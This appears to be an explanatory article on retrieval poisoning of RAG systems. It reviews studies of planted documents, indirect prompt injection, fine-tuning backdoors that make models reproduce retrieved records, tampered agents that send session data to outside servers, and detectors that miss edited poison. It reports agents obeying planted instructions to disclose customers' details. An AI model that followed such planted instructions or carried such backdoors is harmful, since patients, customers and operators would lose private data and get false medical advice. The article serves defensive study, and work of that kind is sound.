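# Consequences of retrieval poisoning: exposed personal information, false medical advice and weakened refusals

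## How retrieval works and what it means to poison it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents related to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. A language model on its own has only the information it learned in training, which goes out of date, and it sometimes makes fluent but false statements. Retrieval eases both problems. A hospital can build an assistant on its own guidelines, and a search engine can answer from pages published that morning, without retraining the model.

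Anyone who can write to the documents a retrieval system searches has some influence over its answers. Retrieval poisoning means planting a document among them, or altering one already there, so that the system will retrieve it and answer differently. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) listed three harms that could follow: exposed personal information, false treatment advice, and answers containing material the model would normally refuse to give.

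### From the corpus to the citation

A patient might ask a hospital's assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. The assistant searches a corpus, a collection of documents the hospital has already assembled, such as patient leaflets, clinical guidelines and perhaps journal abstracts. Software has cut each document into chunks of a few hundred words and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a leaflet on painkillers is near one on arthritis and far from a parking map.

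When the question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too. The retriever, which ranks documents by how closely they match a question, compares this embedding with each chunk's. A common method multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds the products. In an invented example that uses two numbers per embedding instead of the usual hundreds, the question is (0.8, 0.6), a leaflet on ibuprofen and blood pressure is (0.7, 0.6), and the parking map is (0.1, 0.2). The leaflet scores 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 and the map 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, so the leaflet ranks higher. Older retrievers such as BM25 count the words that the question and document share instead of using embeddings, and give extra weight to rare words. Some systems run both kinds of retriever and merge the results, and some add a reranker, a slower model that rescores the best candidates.

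The system adds only the top few chunks, often between two and ten, to the developer's instructions and the patient's question. The language model then generates an answer from the combined text, usually with citations that link to the documents.

Large consumer products follow the same sequence. Google explains in its guidance for website owners that its ranking systems retrieve pages from the search index, and its systems then review the information on those pages to generate a response. The response includes clickable links to supporting pages. The model also runs several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a weedy lawn can lead to separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A page can therefore be used in the answer without closely matching what the user typed.

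### What the ranking leaves out

The leaflet's score of 0.92 doesn't depend on whether the leaflet is right. A leaflet on the same subject with the opposite advice would use nearly the same words, have a similar embedding and score about as well. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026), a study of medical systems, notes that embedding retrieval ranks by closeness of meaning and keyword retrieval by word frequency, and that neither measures factual quality.

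In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) paired documents that answered a question with documents that did not, but had surface features that retrievers favour, such as brevity and literal word matches. When several of these features were combined, even the best retrievers they tested chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models that received the favoured documents then performed 34% worse than models that received no documents. The pairs were synthetic and built to bring out this weakness, so the figures describe a worst case rather than ordinary searches.

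Retrievers carry some knowledge of the world because developers build them on language models, but this knowledge doesn't work as a fact check. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on short template sentences. The more likely an answer was according to the underlying language model, the higher the retriever tended to score passages that mentioned it. The tendency was weaker but still present when the passage stated a different relation from the one in the question, so a sentence could score higher for containing the expected name even though it didn't answer the question. This bias helps when the familiar answer is correct, but it can bring up outdated answers when facts have changed.

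Web search is a partial exception. Google says its core ranking systems focus on high-quality content, other systems block spam, and its AI features depend on both. Quality ranking makes it harder for a stranger's page to reach the top, but it rates pages and sites, so a false sentence on a well-regarded site can still get through.

### Instructions and documents in one stream

The second weakness is in the model. Developers may put their own instructions at the top of a prompt and the retrieved documents below, under a heading, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in databases. Attackers typed commands into fields meant for data, and engineers eventually solved this by making databases treat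 anything in those fields only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, wherever that text came from.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that a model reads, rather than in the user's own message. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to a recruiter's screening software but addresses it through text in a CV that is hidden from the recruiter.

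Developers try to train their models to separate instructions from retrieved text. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, directs the model to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. Other developers mark retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but argues that the underlying technology does not make this distinction and that some risk will always remain. On that view, it is safer to limit what the assistant can do once an injection succeeds.

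### What a poisoned document can carry

*RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit MITRE, says that planted content may be false or misleading information, or instructions to the model. Xian and colleagues' experiments also include planted personal data, which is information about a person that an attacker already holds and puts in the corpus for others to see.

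A safeguard against one of these can be useless against another. A model that perfectly obeyed Anthropic's rule would ignore a planted command, but it could still repeat a planted falsehood, which contains no command to ignore. Fact-checking might catch the falsehood, but it wouldn't catch a planted home address if the address were accurate.

Retrieval poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes how training-data poisoning can embed weaknesses that stay hidden until later. Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to spread medical errors but matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. An error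 learned this way stays in the model until someone retrains or replaces it. A poisoned document, by contrast, works as soon as the system indexes it, without any training, and deleting it from the corpus removes the source of the error.

The other related attack is a user's own attempt at a jailbreak, in which the user writes a prompt to make a model produce content that its safety training or filters should block. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a retrieval poisoning attacker does not need to touch the model or the user's prompt, and the user may have asked an innocent question. Their survey of 135 studies therefore leaves out jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone.

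### The three harms and who suffers them

Exposure of personal information covers two different events. With planted personal data, the assistant shows strangers details that an attacker already had. The victim is the person described, who may never have used the assistant or heard of it. Xian and colleagues call this leakage, which is a little misleading, since the harm is that more people see the details, not that the assistant gives away a secret its owner had entrusted to it. In data exfiltration, which is closer to the ordinary sense of a leak, private data that the assistant can read passes to someone not entitled to it, for instance because a planted instruction directed the assistant to send it. Here the victims are the user or organisation whose files the assistant searches, along with everyone who appears in those files. That can be many people, because such a store can include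 the majority of an organisation's internal documents, as MITRE warns in *RAG Databases*.

False medical advice harms patients who follow it or whose clinicians do. The error may be a wrong dose or an entirely invented illness, such as bixonimania, which chatbots reported as real. Hospital safeguards cover only part of the problem. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, point out that much real-world medical use now involves patients consulting general consumer tools directly, beyond the reach of any clinical institution.

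It is harder to identify the victim when a model's refusals are weakened. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but a retrieved document may lead a model to comply anyway. The user may be happy with the answer, in which case the people at risk are those it could be used against. If the answer encourages self-harm, the user is at risk. The harm also depends on whether the answer adds anything to the document, because anyone who could find the document could have read it without the assistant.

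### Four links

All three harms depend on the same chain of events. A poisoned document must enter the corpus, the retriever must select it for someone's question, and its presence must change the answer. Someone must then act on that answer or see something in it that they should not. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* describes much the same path, from getting content into a victim's database to influencing a user, and notes that the attack abuses the user's trust in the system. Citations are part of that trust because they show where a statement came from, but the system can cite a poisoned document like any other source.

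An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose that a poisoned document is already in the corpus and that people ask 1,000 questions matching it. The retriever selects the document 80% of the time, which leaves 800 cases. The model repeats its content in 30% of those, or 240 answers. Readers act on 10% of those answers, so 24 people act:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 24

Anyone who heard only the first percentage would imagine a problem more than thirty times as large. But planted personal data does harm when a stranger sees it, so the same figures give 240 exposures. If the document had only a one-in-four chance of entering the corpus, the expected number of people acting would drop from 24 to six.

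Each percentage in the calculation applies only to cases in which the previous step succeeded. Multiplying a retrieval figure from one study by an answer figure from another is therefore risky, because the questions, documents and models will differ. The measures' similar names can also cause confusion. The retrieval success rate is the share of test questions for which the planted document is among the top results. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the output meets the study's own definition of a successful attack, and those definitions vary widely.

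Most studies measure only one step of an attack. Experimenters usually assume that an attacker can get a document into the corpus, and put it there themselves. Defenders also give this step little attention. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by poisoning the knowledge source before retrieval, while only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting that source.

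*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures retrieval, not what a model does afterwards. In one test on 300 scientific queries, at least one planted document reached the top ten every time, but for 54.7% of the queries the top ten also contained genuine evidence. A model given both might rely on either. Laboratory retrieval may also be simpler than retrieval in practice. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), most poisoning studies index whole documents and rank them once, whereas production systems typically split documents into chunks and rerank them.

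Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured retrieval and answers separately across 432 configurations and 100 pairs of similar questions from two datasets. When a poisoned passage was among those retrieved, the model could repeat its claim, answer correctly, or abstain. Changing only the language model, from one to another, shifted the attack success rate by about 17 percentage points, and the more vulnerable model abstained less often. Adding a second, clean copy of the document collection lowered the rate by about four points, but poisoning that copy as well eliminated the reduction.

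Patil and colleagues argue that offline tests can show whether a model's outputs are plausible, but not whether care gets better or worse when people rely on them. To find that out, they want trials that compare clinicians using the model with usual care and record decisions, delays and adverse events.

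## Experiments on whether planted documents are retrieved

In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Xian and colleagues named exposed personal information, false medical advice and weakened refusals as harms of retrieval poisoning. Their experiments tested whether the retriever selects a planted document, a step that comes before any of these harms. The high success rates they report measure how often this step succeeded, but are easy to mistake for rates of harm.

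### The medical and legal tests

The medical test covered all 225 combinations of three corpora, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of planted content. One corpus was 18 textbooks cut into about 126,000 passages. Another was StatPearls, a clinical reference work, with about 301,000 passages. The third was a random sample of about two million abstracts from PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature. Contriever is a general-purpose retriever, SPECTER is for scientific papers and MedCPT is for biomedical searches. The 7,663 questions came from medical exams and biomedical research.

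The planted content was invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and three sets of false statements on general topics such as novelists and Dutch holidays. The team aimed each planted document at a particular question, added it to the corpus, asked the question, and counted a success if the document ranked first or second. They tried three versions of each kind of content and averaged the results.

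Success rates ranged from 0.58 to 1.0 when a place in the top two counted as success, and from 0.56 to 1.0 when only first place counted. The table gives the lowest and highest top-two rates for each question set and retriever, across all corpora and kinds of content.

| Question set | Average length (tokens) | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–1.0 | 0.99–1.0 |
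| MMLU-Med | 63 | 0.71–0.85 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.80–0.84 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.63–0.92 | 0.61–0.68 |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.71–0.84 |
| BioASQ | 17 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.58–0.64 |

Xian and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness is similar across retrievers holds for MedQA, whose questions are long case descriptions, but not for BioASQ. On BioASQ, Contriever selected the planted document about 60% of the time and the other two retrievers at least 80%. Xian and colleagues also suggest that PubMedQA's high rates come from its longer questions, but by their own count its questions are among the shortest.

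The 225 combinations are also not all independent. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 rates on StatPearls match the corresponding PubMed rates to two decimal places, although the PubMed sample was more than six times as large. The paper doesn't discuss this. The size and content of the corpus may have hardly affected the outcome for these two retrievers, in which case the PubMed figures add little to the StatPearls ones.

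An attacker will rarely know a question's exact wording, so the team had GPT-4 rephrase the questions in three of the sets and repeated the test on the textbooks. Rates then ranged from 0.52 to 0.98. The paper calls the decrease slight, which is mostly true for MedQA, but the rate for one kind of planted content fell from 0.81 to 0.52 on MMLU-Med questions with MedCPT. Some rates rose, including all those for PubMedQA with Contriever.

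In another test, GPT-4 generated 100 questions that doctors might ask. The team repeated the whole procedure for these questions, again planting documents aimed at them, and the average success rate was about 0.92. The attack therefore works on other plausible questions, but this test didn't include any that the attacker had failed to foresee.

The team found much the same in law. With Australian legal questions and two retrievers, success rates were between 0.78 and 0.92.

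All these figures measure retrieval. The team did not measure whether a language model repeated the planted text, so the results are not evidence of leaked data, harmed patients or jailbroken models. The personal details were synthetic, as in the paper's example of an invented accounting student. The five kinds of content also did not cover all three harms. The invented diagnoses were the closest to false medical advice, and none of the five was designed to weaken a model's refusals. A rate of 0.8 means that the planted document reached the top two results for four in five of the questions the attacker had prepared for, not that four in five patients would get a planted document.

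### Why other text can outrank genuine documents

A retriever always returns something, even though the best genuine document may match the question only loosely. Xian and colleagues measured how close the match was by the angle between a question's embedding and the embeddings of the five closest textbook passages. The angle is 0° when two embeddings point in the same direction and 90° when they have nothing in common by this measure. Retrievers often use the cosine of the angle, which is 1 at 0° and 0 at 90°.

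For Contriever, the average angle between the embeddings of questions and genuine documents was about 70°, a cosine of 0.34. Any text whose embedding is at 60° to the question has a cosine of 0.5, so it would rank above a genuine document at the average angle if the retriever compared only angles.

Loose matches explain only part of the result. MedCPT's genuine matches were much closer than Contriever's, with average angles of 41° to 53°, which left less room for planted text. Yet on the same textbooks, MedCPT selected the planted document for 93% to 99% of BioASQ questions, compared with 60% to 64% for Contriever.

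The experiments also tested only the first ranking, without a reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested six earlier attacks on 500 general-knowledge questions. The model gave the attacker's answer in 37% to 86% of cases without a reranker and in 2% to 35% with one. The reranker was trained only on clean documents, and it slightly improved accuracy when there was no attack. But a newer attack succeeded in 72% of cases despite the reranker. Tests without a reranker can therefore overstate the danger from older attacks, but a reranker that stops those attacks may not stop newer ones.

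### Who can write to the corpus

Xian and colleagues planted the documents themselves. They suggest that an attacker could do the same by creating a Wikipedia page or entering a fake patient's details in a medical database. They also argue that an attacker could add false information to PubMed because it is publicly accessible.

The public can read PubMed but can't add records to it directly. The US National Library of Medicine runs the database, and most records come from the publishers of journals it has reviewed and accepted. Others come from its full-text archive, PubMed Central, and from a collection of books. To add a record, an outsider would usually have to get a paper into an accepted journal first.

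Fraudsters do get fabricated papers published, and journals have retracted thousands of them. A sham trial that supports the wrong dose might pass peer review, but an abstract containing a stranger's phone number or a false statement about Dutch holidays would be much less likely to. PubMed is therefore a more plausible route for false medical advice than for planted personal data, and retrieval rates don't measure this difference.

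Preprint servers are easier to plant documents on. medRxiv, for example, screens submissions for plagiarism, unscientific content and possible danger to public health, but it posts papers without peer review. There were preprints about the invented illness bixonimania.

The public can't add text directly to a hospital's files, but outside text still gets in through referral letters, scanned documents and patients' messages. An assistant can retrieve that text only if the hospital has chosen to index it. Staff can write to many records directly, and so can anyone who steals a staff member's login.

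Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but search engines' quality ranking makes it harder to get that page retrieved. Anyone can also edit most Wikipedia articles, although other editors undo many bad changes.

Planted documents were retrieved about as often among textbook passages as among PubMed abstracts, even though an outsider has almost no way to add a page to a published textbook. The attacker would need access to the operator's own copy. The retrieval rate therefore depends little on how easily an attacker can add documents to the corpus.

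Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a safeguard against that kind of tampering. The administrator computes a code from each public entry's text, its embedding and a secret key, and stores the code with the entry. If someone alters the entry, the code no longer matches and the system restores the earlier version. The check doesn't detect entries that were false from the start, so a fraudulent paper that the administrator imported in good faith would pass.

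Xu and colleagues classed four defence papers as mainly protecting the knowledge source. Two are about recording where documents came from, and the others are about tracing a bad answer back to its source.

### A detector and its false alarms

An operator who can't control who writes to a source can screen documents before adding them. Xian and colleagues propose a detector for this, which works in four steps:

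1. The operator collects a trusted set of clean documents related to the questions that need protection, and converts them into embeddings.
2. Software finds the centre of these embeddings and measures how widely they spread in each direction.
3. Software scores each new document by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the trusted documents vary little.
4. The detector flags the document if its score is above the 95th percentile of the trusted documents' own scores.

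The score in the third step is the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the new document's embedding, μ is the centre and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes the spread. In an invented example with two directions, the trusted documents have a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. A document two units from the centre scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1 if it lies along the first direction and 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16 if it lies along the second. The ordinary distance is the same in both cases, but the second position is far more unusual for this collection.

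Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and a small trusted set gives an unreliable estimate of the spread in each. The detector therefore uses shrinkage, which blends the estimate with an even spread in all directions. Too much blending removes the information the detector depends on. In the team's tests, detection fell from 99% with the least blending to between 95% and 98% with the most.

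The new detector found over 98% of the planted documents in the medical tests and over 95% of those from an earlier attack by other researchers. A simpler check, which used only the overall size of each embedding, found fewer than half with MedCPT and SPECTER. With Contriever, it did nearly as well as the new detector.

These rates leave out the clean documents that the detector would flag. The cut-off is set so that about 5% of the trusted documents score above it. The paper reports no separate false-alarm rate for new clean documents, but if they score like the trusted ones, about 5% of them would be flagged too.

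Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 new documents, of which 10 are poisoned. The detector flags nearly all of the 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 clean ones:

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The hospital now has about 510 flagged documents, of which about 10 are poisoned. It can delete them all and lose 500 useful documents, or pay someone to review them. On the full PubMed collection, which had 23.9 million abstracts when the team described it, wrongly flagging 5% of harmless documents would mean about 1.2 million false alarms.

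The assumption behind this calculation may be too optimistic. The trusted documents all relate to a chosen set of questions, so a clean document on another subject could be far from their centre. A hospital that protected its questions about heart drugs might get many more false alarms from its dermatology leaflets.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a detector called DRS that also looks for documents that stand out in directions where clean ones vary little. On medical text, it missed 70% of planted documents and flagged 3.5% of clean ones. This shows that the general approach can fail, but it doesn't refute Xian and colleagues' 98%, because both the detector and the documents were different.

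Their work also shows that the detector's performance depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. In an earlier draft, they estimated the spread of 384-dimensional embeddings from 199 documents, and their version of DRS flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents. After they used more documents and corrected the cut-off, the figure fell to 3.5%. Shrinkage is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but an operator would still have to check the false-alarm rate on clean documents not used to set up the detector.

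### Screening a whole collection

In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on large collections. Their method, which doesn't need a trusted set, looks for groups of three or more documents that are all unusually similar to one another, because attackers often plant several documents for the same question.

CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.8% of 2.68 million clean documents, or about 48,000. The researchers had planted 500 documents. Against one attack, CleanBase found about 450 of them, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents was planted. It missed 9.6% of the planted documents in that attack and 72.6% in another.

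Removing every document that CleanBase flagged still helped, cutting one attack's success rate from 97% to 6% on a second collection. Answers to ordinary questions got only slightly worse, because other documents in these collections contained the same facts. A hospital may not have such substitutes. CleanBase could flag its only current guideline on a rare condition, along with two older versions, because the three look very similar.

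The trade-off was sharper for two existing detectors, which check each document separately for signs of injected instructions. On the same 2.68 million documents, PromptGuard flagged 35.9% of clean documents. DataSentinel flagged only 0.7% of a clean sample but missed about 99% of the planted documents in three of the four attacks designed for retrieval systems. Such detectors have little to detect in a document that contains a false statement but no command.

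### Filters that work at question time

Other filters run after someone asks a question and inspect only the few documents the retriever has selected. Many studies report near-perfect detection with this approach. Kumar and Sahaym argue that the tests were often too easy, because researchers had built the test documents in a way that left an incidental feature a filter could recognise without assessing the content.

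They removed only this feature from planted documents published with an earlier attack. The retriever still selected 93% of the documents for their target questions, but RAGuard, a filter that had missed 19% of the originals, missed 76% of the edited versions. Of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed, eight verifiably used documents with the same feature and five used documents with a different feature that marked them as planted.

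Twelve of the 21 gave no false-alarm rate at the cut-off the filter would use, some because they judged filters by attack success alone. A filter can rank planted documents as more suspicious than clean ones and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. In one medical test of Kumar and Sahaym's own detector, a randomly chosen planted document scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 95% of the time. But at its normal cut-off, the detector let through 98.6% of the planted documents. With the cut-off moved to allow 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32%.

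These tests were small, with 40 evaluation questions for each of four corpora, and most of the filters were the researchers' own re-implementations. The researchers also ran the original code for TrustRAG, a filter that removes suspicious clusters of documents. It removed 99% of the planted documents that reached the top five, but for 84 of 100 questions it removed every document, which would have left the model with nothing to answer from. Planted documents had filled all five places for most of those questions, so there was often no genuine document to keep.

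Filters can also make retrieval less useful when there is no attack. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports a test on 200 clean questions from each of two datasets. Without a defence, an independent judge marked 87 answers correct on one dataset and 92 on the other. With TrustRAG, the numbers fell to 29 and 45. Most of the lost answers became uncertain, and few became wrong. That might be acceptable in a drug-dosing tool but would make a general assistant much less useful.

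Like the medical retrieval tests, nearly all defence studies are also limited by fixing the questions in advance. According to Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers study attacks on a broad range of future questions, or on records the attacker doesn't yet know about. Only two of 56 defence papers address such attacks, and both are about protecting private data.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

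When screening fails, an operator can still try to find the document responsible and remove it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that records the passages the model received for each question. After a bad answer, the system hides parts of those passages one at a time and runs the model again. If the bad answer disappears, the hidden part probably caused it. The search then narrows from a passage to a sentence to a short phrase, so the operator can remove a false claim and keep the rest of the passage.

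The researchers tested this with five attacks, six language models and two collections. The accuracy score is 1 if the system marks exactly the planted text and 0 if it marks none of it. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on the easier collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the harder one. Rival methods that the researchers had adapted to mark short phrases scored between 0.31 and 0.82 on the easier collection.

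In the same tests, two models with the same kind of poisoned evidence available responded very differently. On the easier collection, Gemma, a small open model from Google, repeated a planted claim in 86% to 95% of cases. GPT-5 mini, a newer model from OpenAI, did so in 3% to 6% and nearly always declined to answer. A retrieval success rate alone would have given little indication of this difference.

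Tracing begins only after someone notices that an answer is wrong, and a patient who believes a false dose has no reason to report it. The operator must also have kept the exact passages used for each answer. In a hospital, those records could contain patients' details and would need protection too.

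## Experiments on the exposure of personal information

Researchers use the word leakage for both planted personal data and data exfiltration, but the two differ in what the attacker gains.

Suppose a man knows his former partner's address and psychiatric diagnosis. He mentions both in a letter to a hospital, which adds the letter to the files its assistant searches. The assistant then shows the details to staff who ask a matching question. The man learns nothing new by planting this personal data, because he supplied it himself.

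Suppose instead that his letter contains an instruction for the assistant to email him other patients' records. When a doctor asks for a summary of the day's post, the assistant obeys the instruction. Exfiltration like this could give him everything the assistant can read.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few state what form of leakage they protect against. Most of the experiments concern private data that a system already holds. Xian and colleagues tested planted personal data, but the details were synthetic and the experiment did not test whether a model would repeat them.

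### Extraction without poisoning

A RAG system can reveal private text even when nobody has tampered with it, so the effect of poisoning is any additional exposure it causes. The amount of private text that could leak depends on the corpus. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 articles on medical chatbots. Many of these chatbots search textbooks or clinical guidelines, which contain little private information, but at least one searches electronic medical records, where a leak would expose patients' information.

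The simplest way to get text out of such a system is to ask for it. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues published a method for users to make a model repeat the documents it had retrieved. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this method and two others on three small open models, using four sets of medical questions. They counted an attempt as successful if the model reproduced at least one of the top three retrieved documents.

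Zeng and colleagues' method succeeded in 32% to 45% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the question set, and in 18% to 52% on Qwen2.5 7B. A method by Qi and colleagues succeeded more often, in 59% to 73% of attempts on Llama and 62% to 89% on Qwen. Both methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on Gemma 2B, which Peng and colleagues attribute to that model's poor response to the instructions these methods use.

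Peng and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can make a model harder to exploit this way, but their results are mixed. On every question set, fine-tuning lowered the success of Qi and colleagues' method on Llama and Qwen but raised the success of Zeng and colleagues' method on Qwen. The corpus was public medical literature, so the tests measured how readily models copy retrieved text and did not expose any patient's private information.

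### Sensitive details in ordinary medical answers

Private details can come out even when the user isn't hostile. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat sensitive facts while answering ordinary clinical questions. They used a language model to add invented facts to summaries of published case reports. These facts covered stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances and details that might identify someone. A second model then wrote questions that were easier to answer well with those facts. The retrieved text was always the right text and had not been poisoned.

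An answer counted as a leak if it revealed at least one of the added facts. The published results cover 738 test cases and eight models, although the paper gives the number of models as nine. With no instruction about privacy, the share of answers that were leaks ranged from 70% (GPT-5-nano) to 98% (Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2). An instruction to protect privacy reduced leaks much more in some models than in others. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 89% to 61%, while Qwen 3.6's stayed at about 86%.

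The instruction worked best on details that might identify someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed 36% of these facts without it and 6% with it. For facts about mental health, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. Removing names from records before indexing them also gives only partial protection, because a rare diagnosis combined with an unusual living situation can still identify a patient.

These rates come from an automatic judge, which human raters agreed with only some of the time. In a sample of 350 answers from seven models, the judge found leaks in 64% and the raters in 47%. The judge found leaks in twice as many of Qwen 3.6's answers as the raters did. It found leaks in fewer of GPT-5-nano's answers (28% against 41%), which averaged 652 words, perhaps because it read long answers in pieces. The length of its answers may therefore partly explain why GPT-5-nano appeared to leak less than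 the other models.

The word "leak" is a larger problem here. Guan and colleagues illustrate a leak with an answer that tells a patient, among other things, that the patient is living in a car. The patient already knows this, and a doctor planning the discharge would need to. The study reasonably treats privacy as revealing no more than the purpose requires, but its rates of 70% to 98% show how readily models repeat sensitive text, not how often strangers learn patients' secrets. Repeating the text becomes a breach when the reader has no right to it.

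### Backdoors in the model

Peng and colleagues then measured how much more a system reveals if an attacker has tampered with the model's training. This is training-data poisoning rather than retrieval poisoning, because the corpus is unchanged. The attacker corrupts a small part of the fine-tuning data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word in the user's question triggers. A hospital could acquire such a model by downloading one already fine-tuned for medical questions. The attacker must also be able to question the finished system.

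With 5% of the fine-tuning data corrupted, Llama reproduced retrieved documents in an average of 82% of attempts, Qwen in 97% and Gemma in 94%. The best ordinary extraction method averaged 36%, 59% and almost zero on versions of the same models fine-tuned without the backdoor. The backdoor therefore made the most difference to Gemma, which had seemed the safest of the three.

Standard quality tests might not detect the backdoor, since Llama's accuracy on medical questions was 53% without it and between 51% and 57% with it. Telling Gemma not to repeat the retrieved documents lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 95%. A filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text stopped word-for-word copying completely, but the attack still succeeded in 43% of attempts when the backdoor made the model paraphrase.

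*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are models that can use tools such as search or email. The tampered agents kept a memory of the user's session and sent its contents to an outside server when certain subjects came up. This happened in more than 94% of cases, in tests covering medicine, education and video streaming. The two defences tested inspected the text coming in from searches but did not directly inspect outgoing requests.

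The experiment used synthetic user profiles and confined the tools to a test environment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. The study's estimates of how much an attacker could collect over a long conversation are weaker, because they assume that the user answers every follow-up question.

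### Agents that read planted instructions

An attacker who can't influence the model's training has to rely on text the agent reads while it works. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on a fictitious banking assistant. The assistant carried out tasks for a customer, such as paying a bill or checking a statement, and some of the data it read for these tasks contained a planted instruction to send the customer's details to a stranger.

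The team tested six models on 16 tasks and counted an attack as successful if it exposed any sensitive detail. Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and 40% of the time against Llama 4. The type of data made a large difference. When the instruction was to reveal details such as an address or account balance but no password, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. When the instruction was to reveal only a password, the attack failed every time against every model except Llama 4.

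Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably explains the models' caution about passwords. For customers, this caution is odd, because a bank can reset a password in minutes but can do nothing about a stranger knowing where a customer lives. The caution was also incomplete. In one version of the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed a password in 19% of cases and Llama 4 in 13%. In another, all but two of the models were vulnerable to some degree.

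With 48 tasks instead of 16, the average rate for GPT-4o was about 15%. It was higher for tasks such as looking up account details or handling authorisation, and lower for transfers and payments. A request to look something up resembles the attacker's instruction, which may make that instruction seem less out of place. If so, hospital assistants could be more vulnerable, because their main job is to look things up.

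These rates apply only when the agent has already read the planted text, so they don't account for the chance that a retriever would never select it. The customers and their data were fictional.

### How often current models obey

The six models in the banking test are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. OpenAI published figures for its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an article on the technology news site TechRepublic, reports that indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a web page, file or email, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded against Sol in only about 0.05% of cases. Indirect attacks were therefore around 75 times as likely to succeed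 against Sol, though the two sets of attacks weren't the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as more robust than any earlier Anthropic model on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Google has been more guarded about whether the problem can be solved. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish, a member of Google's security team, writes that this isn't the kind of technical problem you "solve" before moving on.

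OpenAI's 3% can't be compared with the 20% from the banking test to show that the danger has fallen, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success all differ. OpenAI's figures also cover malicious instructions in general, only some of which would involve personal data. As TechRepublic points out, the figures are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

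An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.77% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

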